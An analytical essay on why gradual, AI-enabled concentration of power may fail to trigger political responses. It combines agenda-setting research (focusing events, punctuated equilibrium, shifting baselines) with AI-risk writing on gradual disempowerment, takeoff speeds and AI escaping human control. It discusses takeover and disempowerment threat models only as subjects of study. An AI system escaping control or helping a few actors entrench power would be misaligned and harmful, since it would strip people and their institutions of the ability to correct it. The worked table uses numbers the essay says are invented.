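# Why gradual change fails to trigger political responses to concentrated power

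## What is the claim, and who disputes it?

Political scientists have found that governments often take up a problem only after a sudden and visible event, such as an oil spill or a bank collapse. They have also found that institutions can change a great deal through small steps that no legislature votes on. These findings suggest that if artificial intelligence (AI) lets a few companies or officials gradually gain control over important matters, the political reaction that earlier concentrations of power met might come too late to achieve much, or might not come at all. Other writers draw nearly the opposite lesson and expect gradual change to give societies the time they need to respond.

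*Concentrated power* means the ability of a few companies, officials or agencies to decide matters for many people without effective checks. A company with hundreds of millions of users has concentrated power only if it can settle something important for them, such as who gets a loan, and no court, rival or regulator can make it change course. *Entrenchment* means that the holders of power can defeat the usual means of taking it back: elections, lawsuits, strikes and new laws. A *political response* is any of four steps: the public pays attention; officials put the problem on their agenda, the short list of matters they are seriously working on; a legislature or regulator makes a new rule; or someone enforces it. In practice, one step often happens without the others.

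The claim then runs as follows.

1. Political systems react mainly to sudden, visible events.
2. Power gathered through AI may grow in steps too small to be such events.
3. While it grows, the means of reversing it weaken.
4. So the reaction comes late, or never.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Without it, a late reaction would be worse than an early one but still effective, since a parliament could break up a company or rein in an agency about as well in year twenty as in year five. Premise 2 is hedged with "may" because a steady build-up can still cause an accident or a scandal. People who work on AI safety call such an incident a warning shot, and they disagree about how much one would change.

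### Two meanings of "gradual"

A change can be gradual because it takes a long time, or because it consists of many small steps. Usually both are true, so the difference is easy to miss. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on AI forecasting, gives an example of a change that was gradual only in the second sense. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve without a break, yet on the scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems sudden. The essay calls this "continuous, but fast".

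Power can grow quickly in small steps. If a benefits agency lets one company's AI system decide one per cent of its cases, and adds another one per cent every week, the system will decide more than half of all cases within a year, though no week looks much different from the week before. Power can also grow slowly in large steps, as when a firm buys a major rival once every fifteen years and each purchase makes the news.

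The distinction matters because the two sides of the dispute use "gradual" in different senses. Premise 2 is about the size of each step, while the reply that society will have time to respond is about how long the change takes. In the benefits agency case, the steps are too small to alarm anyone and there is also very little time to respond, so the worry would hold and the reply would fail.

The vocabulary of AI forecasting makes the confusion worse. *Slow takeoff* means AI progress spread over years, with no jump from modest to overwhelming ability within days or months. But *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that smooth progress could well lead to powerful AI sooner than a path with a late jump, because weaker but useful systems speed up research along the way.

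### Three ways of failing to respond

"No response" can describe different situations. People may not notice the change. Perhaps nobody outside the benefits agency, for example, knows what share of its cases the system decides. People may also notice but care more about other things, so most voters dislike the arrangement but choose their candidate based on rents or wages. Or the matter may be a priority and action may still fail, because the agency can no longer run without the company, the company's lobbyists stop the bill, or the regulator has no staff to enforce the law.

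These failures stop a response at different steps. If nobody notices the change, it gets no public attention. If people notice but rank the issue low, it gets attention but doesn't reach the political agenda. When action is blocked, the issue can reach the agenda without leading to a law, or lead to a law that isn't enforced. The failures also need different remedies. Publishing the agency's figures would help with ignorance, but would do little for a government that already knows the figures and cannot act on them. Premise 3 is mostly a prediction that failures will shift towards blocked action over time.

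### From sudden takeover to slow erosion

For years, people writing about catastrophic AI risk mostly imagined an abrupt event, typically a superintelligent system escaping human control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) called this the decisive hypothesis and proposed an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-driven disruptions build up and interact. Manipulation, disinformation, mass surveillance and the loss of trust in ruling institutions each do limited damage, but together they weaken the systems a society relies on until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the story of the boiling frog.

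The scenario does end with a sudden shock, but by then institutions are too fragile to respond to it. It therefore fits the claim that a political response comes late better than the claim that it never comes. It is also a theory of lost resilience more than of power, and it leaves open where the critical thresholds are, so it is hard to say what an observer should measure before the shock.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of power. It starts by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it otherwise. Household spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, and pay for labour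 has taken a stable share of around 60 per cent for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

If AI replaces much of that labour, that dependence ends. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and can ignore its population. Automated police and armies would have no officers who could refuse to fire. This can all happen without a plot, because firms and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to competitors that don't, so each has a reason to hand a bit more control to AI.

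An obvious reply is that one system can correct another, as when the state regulates the market or public opinion restrains the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence also runs the other way, and give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers can likewise spend some of that profit on winning favourable laws and public opinion, which brings more profit. Even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI wealth and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

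This feedback is the most developed argument available for premise 3, and it bears on all three kinds of failure. Fast growth could hide the shift, since people might be getting richer while their share of influence falls. Some would see the shift and prefer the benefits. Those who tried to stop it would face companies and governments that the process had already strengthened. The authors answer "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would simply notice and coordinate, and most of their reasons concern obstacles to action.

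The paper's argument is about incentives, with historical analogies for support. Its strongest mechanisms start to work only after AI has displaced a large part of human labour, and the stable labour share it cites shows how much dependence on people remained when it was written. Rentier states are a reasonable comparison, but their oil income replaced taxes, while their armies and civil services still consisted of people. No historical case can show how far the mechanism extends when soldiers and civil servants are replaced too.

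### The case that gradual change leaves time

AI companies have defended gradual change. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing successively stronger systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI reasoned that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to experience it for themselves.

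*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning in more detail, though its authors say they are not fully convinced by it. Regulation tends to be responsive because officials draft rules for things they can see, and they then need time to approve and apply those rules. Extra time is therefore worth more once powerful systems are in use, but before the most powerful ones exist, than it is earlier. People also learn to cope with a technology by living with it, and a longer transition gives them more chances to learn.

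Another part of the case is in tension with a concern about concentrated power. According to the reconstruction, one advantage of moving early is that only a few companies, nearly all of them Western, lead the field, and a small group can more easily agree to slow down. That may well be right about safety, but it also means that the plan for using the extra time relies on a handful of firms, which is the condition that the extra time would let governments correct.

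The researcher Paul Christiano has given the best-known forecast of slow takeoff. His test, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated at length, is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". If so, AI's growing effects would be visible enough to prompt a public response without a disaster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

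Even a "slow" takeoff, in which output doubles in four years, or one American presidential term, would be very fast for a legislature that needed a decade to pass a major law. Output would grow by about 19 per cent a year, against a normal rate of around 3 per cent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast-takeoff view, doubted that even alarm would lead to useful action. He cited Covid, when the world was in some sense alarmed, yet the US drug regulator kept to its "leisurely pace" and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. This is a fair warning that a frightened government may not do what a well-informed critic would want. But Yudkowsky's complaint was about the quality of the response, and Covid is poor evidence that governments stay passive. They closed borders and schools, and passed and enforced emergency laws, so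 all four steps of a response took place.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a different optimistic argument, starting from institutions, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each proceed at their own speed. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity, because a capable model changes little until organisations rearrange their work around it. They reject fast takeoff altogether, and think that control will stay mainly with people and organisations and that keeping it there requires no drastic policy.

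By November 2026, two of these authors were putting more emphasis on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of its effects depends on how quickly people and organisations change, which is limited by obstacles such as regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback. But they now say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change", and they want societies to become more resilient to harm instead of relying mainly on making AI models safe.

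If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, premise 3 is much weaker for the near future, because courts, voters and unions would keep their leverage while AI spread. But the inertia that slows a ministry's adoption of AI can also slow its attempts to regulate it. The outcome depends on which process is slower, and a general appeal to bottlenecks does not settle that. The "people and organisations" could also be very few. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to bring familiar harms of capitalism such as inequality.

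### Would anyone still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied how AI could enable coups, challenged Kulveit and colleagues on who would keep control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he described as very rough, he found it hard to see how everyone could lose power if engineers solved misalignment, the failure of AI systems to pursue what their owners or users want. Wages might vanish, but income from capital would still go to the humans who own it, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The heads of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of these leaders to strike a deal. Davidson guessed that everyone losing power was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

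Davidson's objection is hardly reassuring about concentrated power. He accepts that most people could lose their influence through markets and competition, without anyone seizing power, while a small group of owners and officials keeps theirs. His objection turns a theory about humanity and machines into one about this small group and everyone else.

Davidson offers one direct argument against the claim. An AI takeover or a coup, he argues, may become apparent only when it is too late, and the powerful would resist any countermeasure. A gradual process, by contrast, is visible as it unfolds, so people will understand it better later and can respond to problems as they emerge, with AI to help them. This argument contradicts premise 3, and it works only if people can still act once they understand the problem. His own scenario gives some reason to doubt that, because the people with the strongest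 motive to respond would have lost their wages and political influence.

In the comments Jan Kulveit replied that people can keep formal control while losing real power. Property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and the person nominally at the head of a large institution often serves it more than they direct it. The British state still does a great deal in the name of the King, who has almost no say in it. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, another co-author also thought that serious disempowerment was possible without any AI takeover.

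A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and a later king lost the American colonies in a war over taxes. Kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after seeing what happened to those who refused. On this reading, the monarchy declined through a series of highly visible fights in which both sides knew what was at stake. Power also passed from one man to a larger group, which is the opposite of the worry about AI. Parliament could win those fights because the king needed its taxes and people to serve in his armies, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove both needs.

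## What makes a sudden event force a problem onto the political agenda?

The idea that governments act mainly after sudden, visible events comes largely from American research on how problems reach the agenda. Much of that research starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the political scientist John Kingdon describes shocks as only one part of why officials take up some problems and leave others alone for years.

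### Three streams and a window

Kingdon described three streams of activity that run more or less independently. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention, which officials hear about through statistics, reports on how existing programmes are doing, and crises. The policy stream holds proposals that specialists, civil servants and lobbyists have worked out, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want and what officials think the public mood is.

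A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, so the proposal can pass. Suppose engineers have warned for years that a certain type of bridge is unsafe, and already have a costed repair plan. A party that promised public works wins an election, and a few months later a bridge collapses. The plan may now pass within weeks. An election can also open a window without a disaster. Either way, somebody has to connect the plan to the problem, because a collapse could lead to any of several repair programmes. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who make this connection. They are advocates, inside or outside government, who put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a chance to push it.

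Statistics alone often fail to put a problem on the political agenda. Kingdon wrote that problems need "a little push", which a crisis can supply. He used the term broadly, and his examples also included a symbol that catches on and an official's personal experience.

### Birkland's five criteria

Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), narrowed the idea so that researchers could measure it. A potential focusing event has to be:

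1. **Sudden.** An earthquake gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days. Suddenness also affects blame. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, point out, officials can put an unforeseeable event down to chance, which they can't easily do with a harm that everyone saw coming.
2. **Uncommon.** Car crashes kill people every day, and for that reason a single crash seldom changes anyone's view of road policy.
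3. **Harmful, or revealing that greater harm is possible.** A near miss at a power station could qualify.
4. **Concentrated in a place or a community of interest.** The victims can then recognise each other and make demands together.
5. **Known to officials and the public at virtually the same time.** Nobody gets a head start in deciding what the event means.

Birkland called focusing events "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will get. The criteria describe only the event, so a researcher can collect events that meet them and then look at how governments responded.

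### From event to law

A sudden event first supplies evidence that a policy has failed. People can then argue that acting sooner would have reduced or prevented the harm. That argument draws in people who had never followed the issue, and their attention makes it harder for the groups that used to settle it among themselves to keep blocking change. An advocate with a finished proposal can then get it adopted.

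American airport security roughly followed this sequence in 2001. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) describes how airlines had hired private firms to screen passengers, and how airlines, airports, regulators and members of Congress had disagreed for years about stricter checks and who should pay for them. The weaknesses were already known. Ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress passed a law that handed screening to the federal government. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 had a similar effect on a long deadlock over tanker safety, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

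Other parts of the response to the attacks of 11 September fit the sequence less well. The FBI and the CIA were the agencies most implicated in failing to stop the attacks. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it moved the Border Patrol and the disaster agency FEMA into the new department, but the FBI and the CIA had enough support to stay out. An exposed failure therefore weakens some incumbents much more than others, and a crisis may not loosen concentrated power if the best-connected organisations come through it intact.

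After the September 11 attacks, Congress also passed a law that was not the best fit for the problem. The Patriot Act, which became law about six weeks later, on 26 October 2001, gave the state more power by widening what police and intelligence agencies could do. Its own supporters said it drew on ideas that had already stalled in Congress, and prosecutors later found it more useful against drug dealing and other crimes than against terrorism.

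### Why earthquakes and hurricanes differ

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. *After Disaster*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his book, lists the factors he expected to change the agenda: media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the discussion, and the tone of their views on existing policy. This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, although both destroy towns and get television coverage.

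Testimony to Congress helps explain the difference. After a particular earthquake, witnesses talked mostly about relief for victims, but when no specific earthquake was under discussion, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief in both situations. So between disasters, people concerned with earthquakes had a policy to defend, criticise and improve, while those concerned with hurricanes had little to argue about except money for repairs.

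Oil spills show that a single event can have a large political effect when it breaks an existing stalemate. The evidence from nuclear accidents is limited, since the United States has had only one famous accident at a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the existing argument over nuclear power.

If this reading of the earthquake and hurricane cases is right, the size of a shock matters less than one might think, and somebody must already have been working on the problem for it to reach the agenda. Preparing proposals in advance may be one of the few parts of the process that advocates control.

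### Events that change little

School shootings in the United States meet all of Birkland's criteria except, by now, rarity. They get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict over what the problem is. Each side heavily promotes its own account and remedy, partly to crowd out the other's. Research they review also suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open after people have experienced several events. This complicates a simple contrast between shocks and slow change, since a series of smaller events might eventually open a window that no single one could.

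Public attention also fades, in a pattern the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle in 1972. It begins with an "alarmed discovery", when public concern jumps. Interest then declines as people learn what a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Birkland was more hopeful than Downs about what can outlast public interest, and the oil and aviation laws support him. But a law can pass without anyone learning much, and Congress often responds to a disaster by putting more money into programmes it has not examined closely.

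In *Policymaking in times of crisis*, which introduces a collection of 14 studies, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) similarly conclude that change after a crisis is selective and depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives. A crisis can also strengthen inertia or produce a mostly symbolic response. They suggest that policymaking in a crisis may not differ much from policymaking in normal times.

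Two of the studies bear on concentrated power. Cavari and Efrat used 19 national polls to compare public reactions to two crises in Israel in 2023, the government's plan to restrict the independence of the courts, announced in January, and the Hamas attack in October. Partisanship and trust in government strongly shaped reactions to only one of the crises. They conclude that security crises can unite a public, while constitutional crises may divide it. A dispute over who should hold power could therefore be highly visible without producing a common demand. Casey and Maley studied Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to claim money back from welfare recipients, often wrongly. They argue that unless leaders openly confront what went wrong, organisations don't learn from such a crisis and soon return to their old routines.

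### COVID-19 and bird flu

Commentators widely called COVID-19 a focusing event. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues checked it against Birkland's definition and found a poor match. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, since American officials had weeks of warning. It also struck the whole world rather than one area, and health officials knew about it at least a week before the American public did.

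COVID took over the political agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and compared these with the number of cases worldwide. By their estimate, each additional 1.7 million COVID cases was associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. Those figures rest on only nine months of the pandemic, but the effect on Congress is hard to doubt, because it passed eleven laws on COVID between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws funded tests, treatment and economic support, but none was meant to prevent the next pandemic.

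So a problem can draw a political response without meeting all of Birkland's criteria. DeLeo and colleagues suggest a continuum, on which a problem that grows fast enough works like a single event. COVID cases went from a handful to millions within months, and milestones such as the first 100,000 deaths also drew attention.

Bird flu is a better test of slow change. The H5N1 strain broke out in South-East Asia in 2003 and never infected more than 120 people in a year. Yet these few cases had a measurable effect on the congressional agenda, and American policymakers reviewed how the government organised itself for health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines. They acted on an indicator, before any catastrophe, which is evidence for the view that gradual change leaves time to respond. But such work can go to waste. Petridou and colleagues report that the Obama administration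 left its successor a pandemic "playbook" that built on years of planning, and that the Trump administration largely ignored it.

### Creeping crises

Researchers who study crises have a name for threats that build up in this way. A creeping crisis, as Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021), in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, define it, has four elements:

- a threat to widely shared values or essential systems that develops gradually, over time and across places;
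- smaller events that foreshadow it;
- attention that rises and falls, and differs between officials, experts and the public;
- a partial or insufficient response from the authorities.

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, an earlier article by Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), gives examples of events that drew attention to long-standing problems. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis, after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had warned about organised crime for years, but politicians professed to be shocked when a killer shot a lawyer, Derk Wiersum, outside his Amsterdam home in 2019. The article also lists the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments, which comes to light in separate episodes such as leaks, hacks and reports of surveillance.

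Boin and colleagues accept that slow threats give authorities "time to act", but they worry that authorities will not use it. Officials may not see that scattered incidents have a common cause, and dealing well with one incident can make things worse, because people stop paying attention while the underlying threat keeps growing.

That mechanism is plausible, but the concept of a creeping crisis can't serve as evidence that slow threats get weak responses, because a weak response is part of its definition. If a government deals with a gradual threat early and well, the threat never counts as a creeping crisis. Bird flu planning would at best be a borderline case. For a fair test, researchers would need to select slow threats first and look at the responses afterwards, which Birkland's definition lets them do for sudden events.

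Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues argue in *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises* that the label "creeping crisis" excludes very little, because almost every crisis turns out to have crept up on someone. They add that the label covers both unnoticed threats and threats in plain sight, which call for different remedies.

### Do advocates do worse in slow crises?

Petridou and colleagues compared three fast crises (the attacks of 11 September, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and a large Swedish forest fire in 2014) with three creeping ones (the Greek debt crisis, COVID-19 in the United States and the Russian invasion of Ukraine). They also distinguished advocates who already had a proposal from people whom events forced to find one.

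Petridou and colleagues expect the biggest innovations when a prepared advocate encounters a fast crisis. Someone who must improvise in a fast crisis will probably adopt a solution that already exists. After the 2014 fire, for example, the head of the fire service in the Swedish town of Sala had his service join a large association based in Stockholm. In creeping crises, they expect gradual change from people under pressure to act, and something close to ordinary politics from prepared advocates, who have to build coalitions over a long period.

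The comparison fits the claim that slow change draws a weaker response, but gives it little support. Petridou and colleagues say they chose the cases to generate hypotheses. The creeping cases are also odd examples of slowness. In the American COVID case, 43 states issued stay-at-home orders in under three weeks. Greece went through severe austerity, but foreign creditors dictated most of the terms at times when the country could no longer borrow. Petridou and colleagues think it is too early to judge outcomes in Ukraine. The fast crises did not reliably produce effective change either. After the tsunami, Sri Lanka adopted a coastal buffer zone and a warning system, but largely failed to carry out its formal reforms effectively. A well-connected civil engineer had more success with new guidelines for safer building.

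The comparison suggests that people act on slow crises at sharp moments, such as a missed debt payment or a hospital close to overflowing. Research that compares steady and sudden changes of the same size could test whether people would also act without such moments.

### A government that cannot do without three firms

In a hypothetical country, three AI firms sell their systems to the government over eight years. The tax office uses them first, to sort returns. Then the welfare ministry uses them to assess disability claims, and later the army uses them to plan its supplies. Each contract saves money, and the civil servants who used to do the work retire or leave. By the eighth year, no large ministry could function for a week without at least one of the firms, which can now largely set their own terms.

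This build-up fails Birkland's first criterion, suddenness, because it doesn't happen on any particular day. It fails the second, rarity, because governments buy software all the time and each new contract looks much like earlier ones. The third, harm, is harder to judge. Birkland's definition covers events that only reveal a possible future harm, and dependence on three suppliers certainly carries that possibility, but a contract renewal reveals it only to someone who is already looking. The build-up fails the fourth criterion, that the harm be concentrated, because the risk is spread over everyone who pays tax or claims a benefit. It fails the fifth, that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time, because the firms and the officials know about the arrangement years before most voters do and have that time to present it as good management.

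COVID dominated politics despite failing three of the five criteria, so this result doesn't prove that the government's dependence would go unchallenged. But COVID spread very fast. Bird flu moved slowly, but officials had a running count of human cases and knew from earlier pandemics what those cases might lead to. The imagined country has no such count and no earlier case to show officials where the dependence could end.

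Suppose one firm's system breaks down and two million pensioners go unpaid for a week. The breakdown meets all five criteria. Ministers would want something to announce within days, and they would choose from existing proposals. The easiest to adopt quickly might well be a backup contract with the other two firms, which would get the pensions paid but leave the government even more dependent on the same three suppliers.

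## Why would a steady build-up draw less response than a shock of the same size?

The government in that imagined country depended on its three suppliers just as much the day before the pension payments failed as it did a week later, but only the failure made ministers act. The best-known explanation for this kind of behaviour is the theory of *punctuated equilibrium* by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in which a policy stays nearly the same for years, then changes a great deal in a short time. The theory explains well why a slow problem would get a late response, but explaining why it might get none requires a further assumption about how people get used to things.

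### Scarce attention

Governments usually have enough information, since agencies, lobbyists and think tanks all have reasons to supply it, but Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that attention is scarce. Leaders can work seriously on only a few matters at once. They leave the rest to officials who follow standard procedures and who, as Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont note, may lack the authority to make important decisions.

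Under these conditions a small group can control policy on an issue for decades. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, and Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes it as control over both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. If everyone regards a ministry's AI contracts as a purchasing matter, purchasing officers and suppliers will settle them. The monopoly breaks when outsiders bring the issue to a different body. *Policy Competition and Friction* gives the example of American tobacco policy, which changed because health agencies took over more of the issue from the Department of Agriculture, not because the department gradually accepted the dangers of smoking. This kind of change requires a rival institution with some claim to the issue, and a new kind of power may not have one yet.

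Scarce attention also distorts how leaders read the information they have. Jones and Baumgartner think that people fix on one or two indicators and neglect the others until they no longer can, whereas a careful decision-maker would give many indicators sensible weights and adjust policy as the total moved. Before newspapers and broadcasters showed photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, there was plenty of information about problems at the prison, but American policymakers treated it as irrelevant. The photographs mainly changed how much weight they gave it. Jones and Baumgartner use the term *disproportionate information processing* for this pattern of responding too little to most signals and too much to a few.

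Something similar may happen with AI. Schiff (2024), as reported by Signé, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda in Congress when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics. Voters could therefore complain about an arrangement on ethical grounds for years without influencing that agenda.

### What the budgets show

Budgets are useful for testing the theory because they record thousands of decisions in the same unit. Jones and Baumgartner charted the yearly percentage changes in each category of American federal spending authority from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. If policymakers had adjusted spending steadily in response to many separate signals, the chart should have looked roughly like a bell curve. Instead, it showed far more very small and very large changes than a bell curve would, and fewer moderate ones. The typical programme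 grew by about 4 per cent a year, but some more than doubled in a single year.

The standard measure of this shape is *kurtosis*. Calculating it means dividing each change's distance from the average by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), raising each result to the fourth power, and averaging them. The fourth power gives extreme cases much more weight, so a change four standard deviations from the average counts 256 times as much as a change one standard deviation away. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

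If half of 100 hypothetical programmes grow by 7 per cent and half shrink by 7 per cent, the kurtosis of the changes is 1. If 98 stay the same, one grows by 50 per cent and one shrinks by 50 per cent, the standard deviation is almost the same but the kurtosis is 50. A high kurtosis therefore means that a few cases account for most of the change.

Other researchers found the same shape in the national budgets of Britain and Germany, and in the budgets of Danish local authorities, American cities and Texas school districts. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues called the pattern a law in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*.

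The pattern also gets stronger where decisions are harder to make. Jones and Sulkin (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, found higher kurtosis in such institutions when they compared 15 sets of American data. Baumgartner (2009) reports the same progression in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A legislator can easily ask a question about a problem, but a budget needs the agreement of many people who can block it. A slow build-up of power might therefore get some public attention and a few hearings long before it leads to a law.

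All this is good evidence that policy moves in bursts, but weaker evidence about why. Perhaps governments make big changes because big things happen. Jones and Baumgartner tested this explanation with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, none of which followed a bell curve, and added them up. With equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, very close to the normal distribution's 3. When one indicator got 80 per cent of the weight, kurtosis rose to 5.65. They conclude that big events can't explain the bursts in budgets, since extreme values in separate signals would average out if policymakers weighed all the signals sensibly.

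That reply depends on the signals being fairly independent. A major war pushes up defence spending, veterans' benefits and debt together, so its effects don't average out. Pooling many programmes can also raise kurtosis by itself if some are more volatile than others. The budget chart also leaves out the order of events, so it can't show whether a large change followed years of neglect.

Budgets also change gradually. In the American records up to 2014, nearly two-thirds of yearly changes were part of runs of at least four years in the same direction. Spending on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, rose from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion, mostly through gradual growth. Governments can keep responding to a slow trend when an existing programme commits them to doing so, but there is seldom such a programme for responding to concentrated power.

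### The same problem at two speeds

*When Bad News Becomes Routine* (2023) provides a more direct test by comparing the 50 American states and Washington DC during the COVID-19 pandemic. States whose health situation worsened over a long period were slower to introduce social distancing than states that reached the same point abruptly. The proposed explanation is that policymakers get used to a long run of small changes, each of which looks like the last.

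This is the closest evidence in this literature for the claim that speed matters separately from size. But part of the result has another explanation. In an epidemic, a steep rise also means many more cases next week, so a governor who reacts sooner to a steep rise may be reading the figures correctly. The states also differed in ways other than the speed of their outbreaks. And even the "slow" outbreaks were part of a pandemic in which most states had issued stay-at-home orders within weeks, which is much faster than a build-up over eight or twenty years.

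### Does ignored pressure build up or fade?

*Friction* means the difficulty of acting and the veto points that keep a political system from changing until pressure passes a threshold. Jones and Baumgartner simulated it with a simple rule. A new signal arrives in each period. If the signal plus the unanswered pressure from earlier periods exceeds the threshold, the government responds in full. Otherwise, it responds partly or not at all, and the unanswered part carries over to the next period.

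Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods. In one run with a high threshold, signals with a kurtosis of about 3 produced policy changes with a kurtosis of about 371. Without friction, the distribution of policy changes had the same shape as that of the signals. Changes in real budgets were even more concentrated at the centre and the extremes than the simulated policy changes, and Jones and Baumgartner accept that friction can't be the full explanation. They suspect that the simulation also needed to include cascades, in which one group's action draws in the next, and the limits of human attention.

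In the simulation, pressure can "blow over" when a signal arrives that points the other way. In a steady build-up, every signal points the same way, so nothing cancels the pressure and it grows until the government acts. If friction were the only obstacle, the response to a slow build-up would therefore be late but large. People who oppose concentrated power could take some comfort from that, since every ignored year would add to the eventual reaction.

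A *shifting baseline*, the tendency to judge the present against the recent past so that slow change comes to look normal, leads to a different prediction. On this view, people act in response to the gap between current conditions and what they consider normal. If their idea of normal keeps moving, last year's concern doesn't fully carry over, and the gap may stop growing well below the threshold for action. This can happen even if nobody forgets anything. For example, a clerk who joins the benefits agency when a company's system already decides half the cases has no reason to find that strange.

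The two mechanisms can operate together. How quickly baselines move in practice has to be measured through experiments and surveys, but a small calculation shows how much the political response depends on that speed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an index measures how concentrated power is, starting at zero and rising by *g* points a year. Each year, people's idea of what is normal moves 40 per cent of the way towards the present. The gap they feel is then

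gap this year = 0.6 × gap last year + *g*

and political action starts when the gap exceeds 15. Every number here is invented, including the threshold.

If the index jumps by 40 points in one year, the gap is 40 and action starts at once. If it rises by 4 points a year, the gap is 4 in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 7.8 in the third. Because 40 per cent of the gap closes each year, it levels off at 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10, where the amount that closes equals the 4 points added. After ten years the index stands at 40, the same level as after the jump, but the felt gap is still just under 10 and nobody has acted. For a steady rise of *g* points a year, the gap tends to *g* ÷ 0.4, so a rise of 6 points a year or less never triggers a response.

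If people judged the same rise of 4 points a year against a fixed starting year, the gap would reach 16 in year 4 and action would start. Friction with full carry-over would also lead to action in year 4, since four ignored signals of 4 points add up to 16. So in this example, the moving baseline alone prevents a response.

Now suppose that a law takes effect two years after action starts, and that power becomes entrenched at 50 points, after which a law no longer works.

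| Rise per year | Action starts | Law takes effect | Index at that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | never | never | – | passes 50 in year 13 with no law |
| 8 points | year 3 | year 5 | 40 | in time |
| 12 points | year 2 | year 4 | 48 | just in time |
| 20 points | year 1 | year 3 | 60 | too late |

Both very slow and very fast growth can avoid being stopped by law. Slow growth never causes enough alarm, while fast growth causes alarm immediately but passes the point of entrenchment before the legislature can pass a law. Among whole-number speeds, the law comes in time for rises of 7 to 12 points a year (and for 16, a quirk of counting in whole years).

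Slow and fast rises need different remedies. With a fixed baseline, a rise of 4 points a year would lead to a law in year 6, when the index was only 24. The baseline would not help with a rise of 20 points a year, which people notice in the first year anyway. Cutting the legislative delay to one year would lead to a law against the faster rise when the index reached 40, but would make no difference to the slower one. The benefits agency that handed over one per cent of its cases every week is a fast case, even though each step was small.

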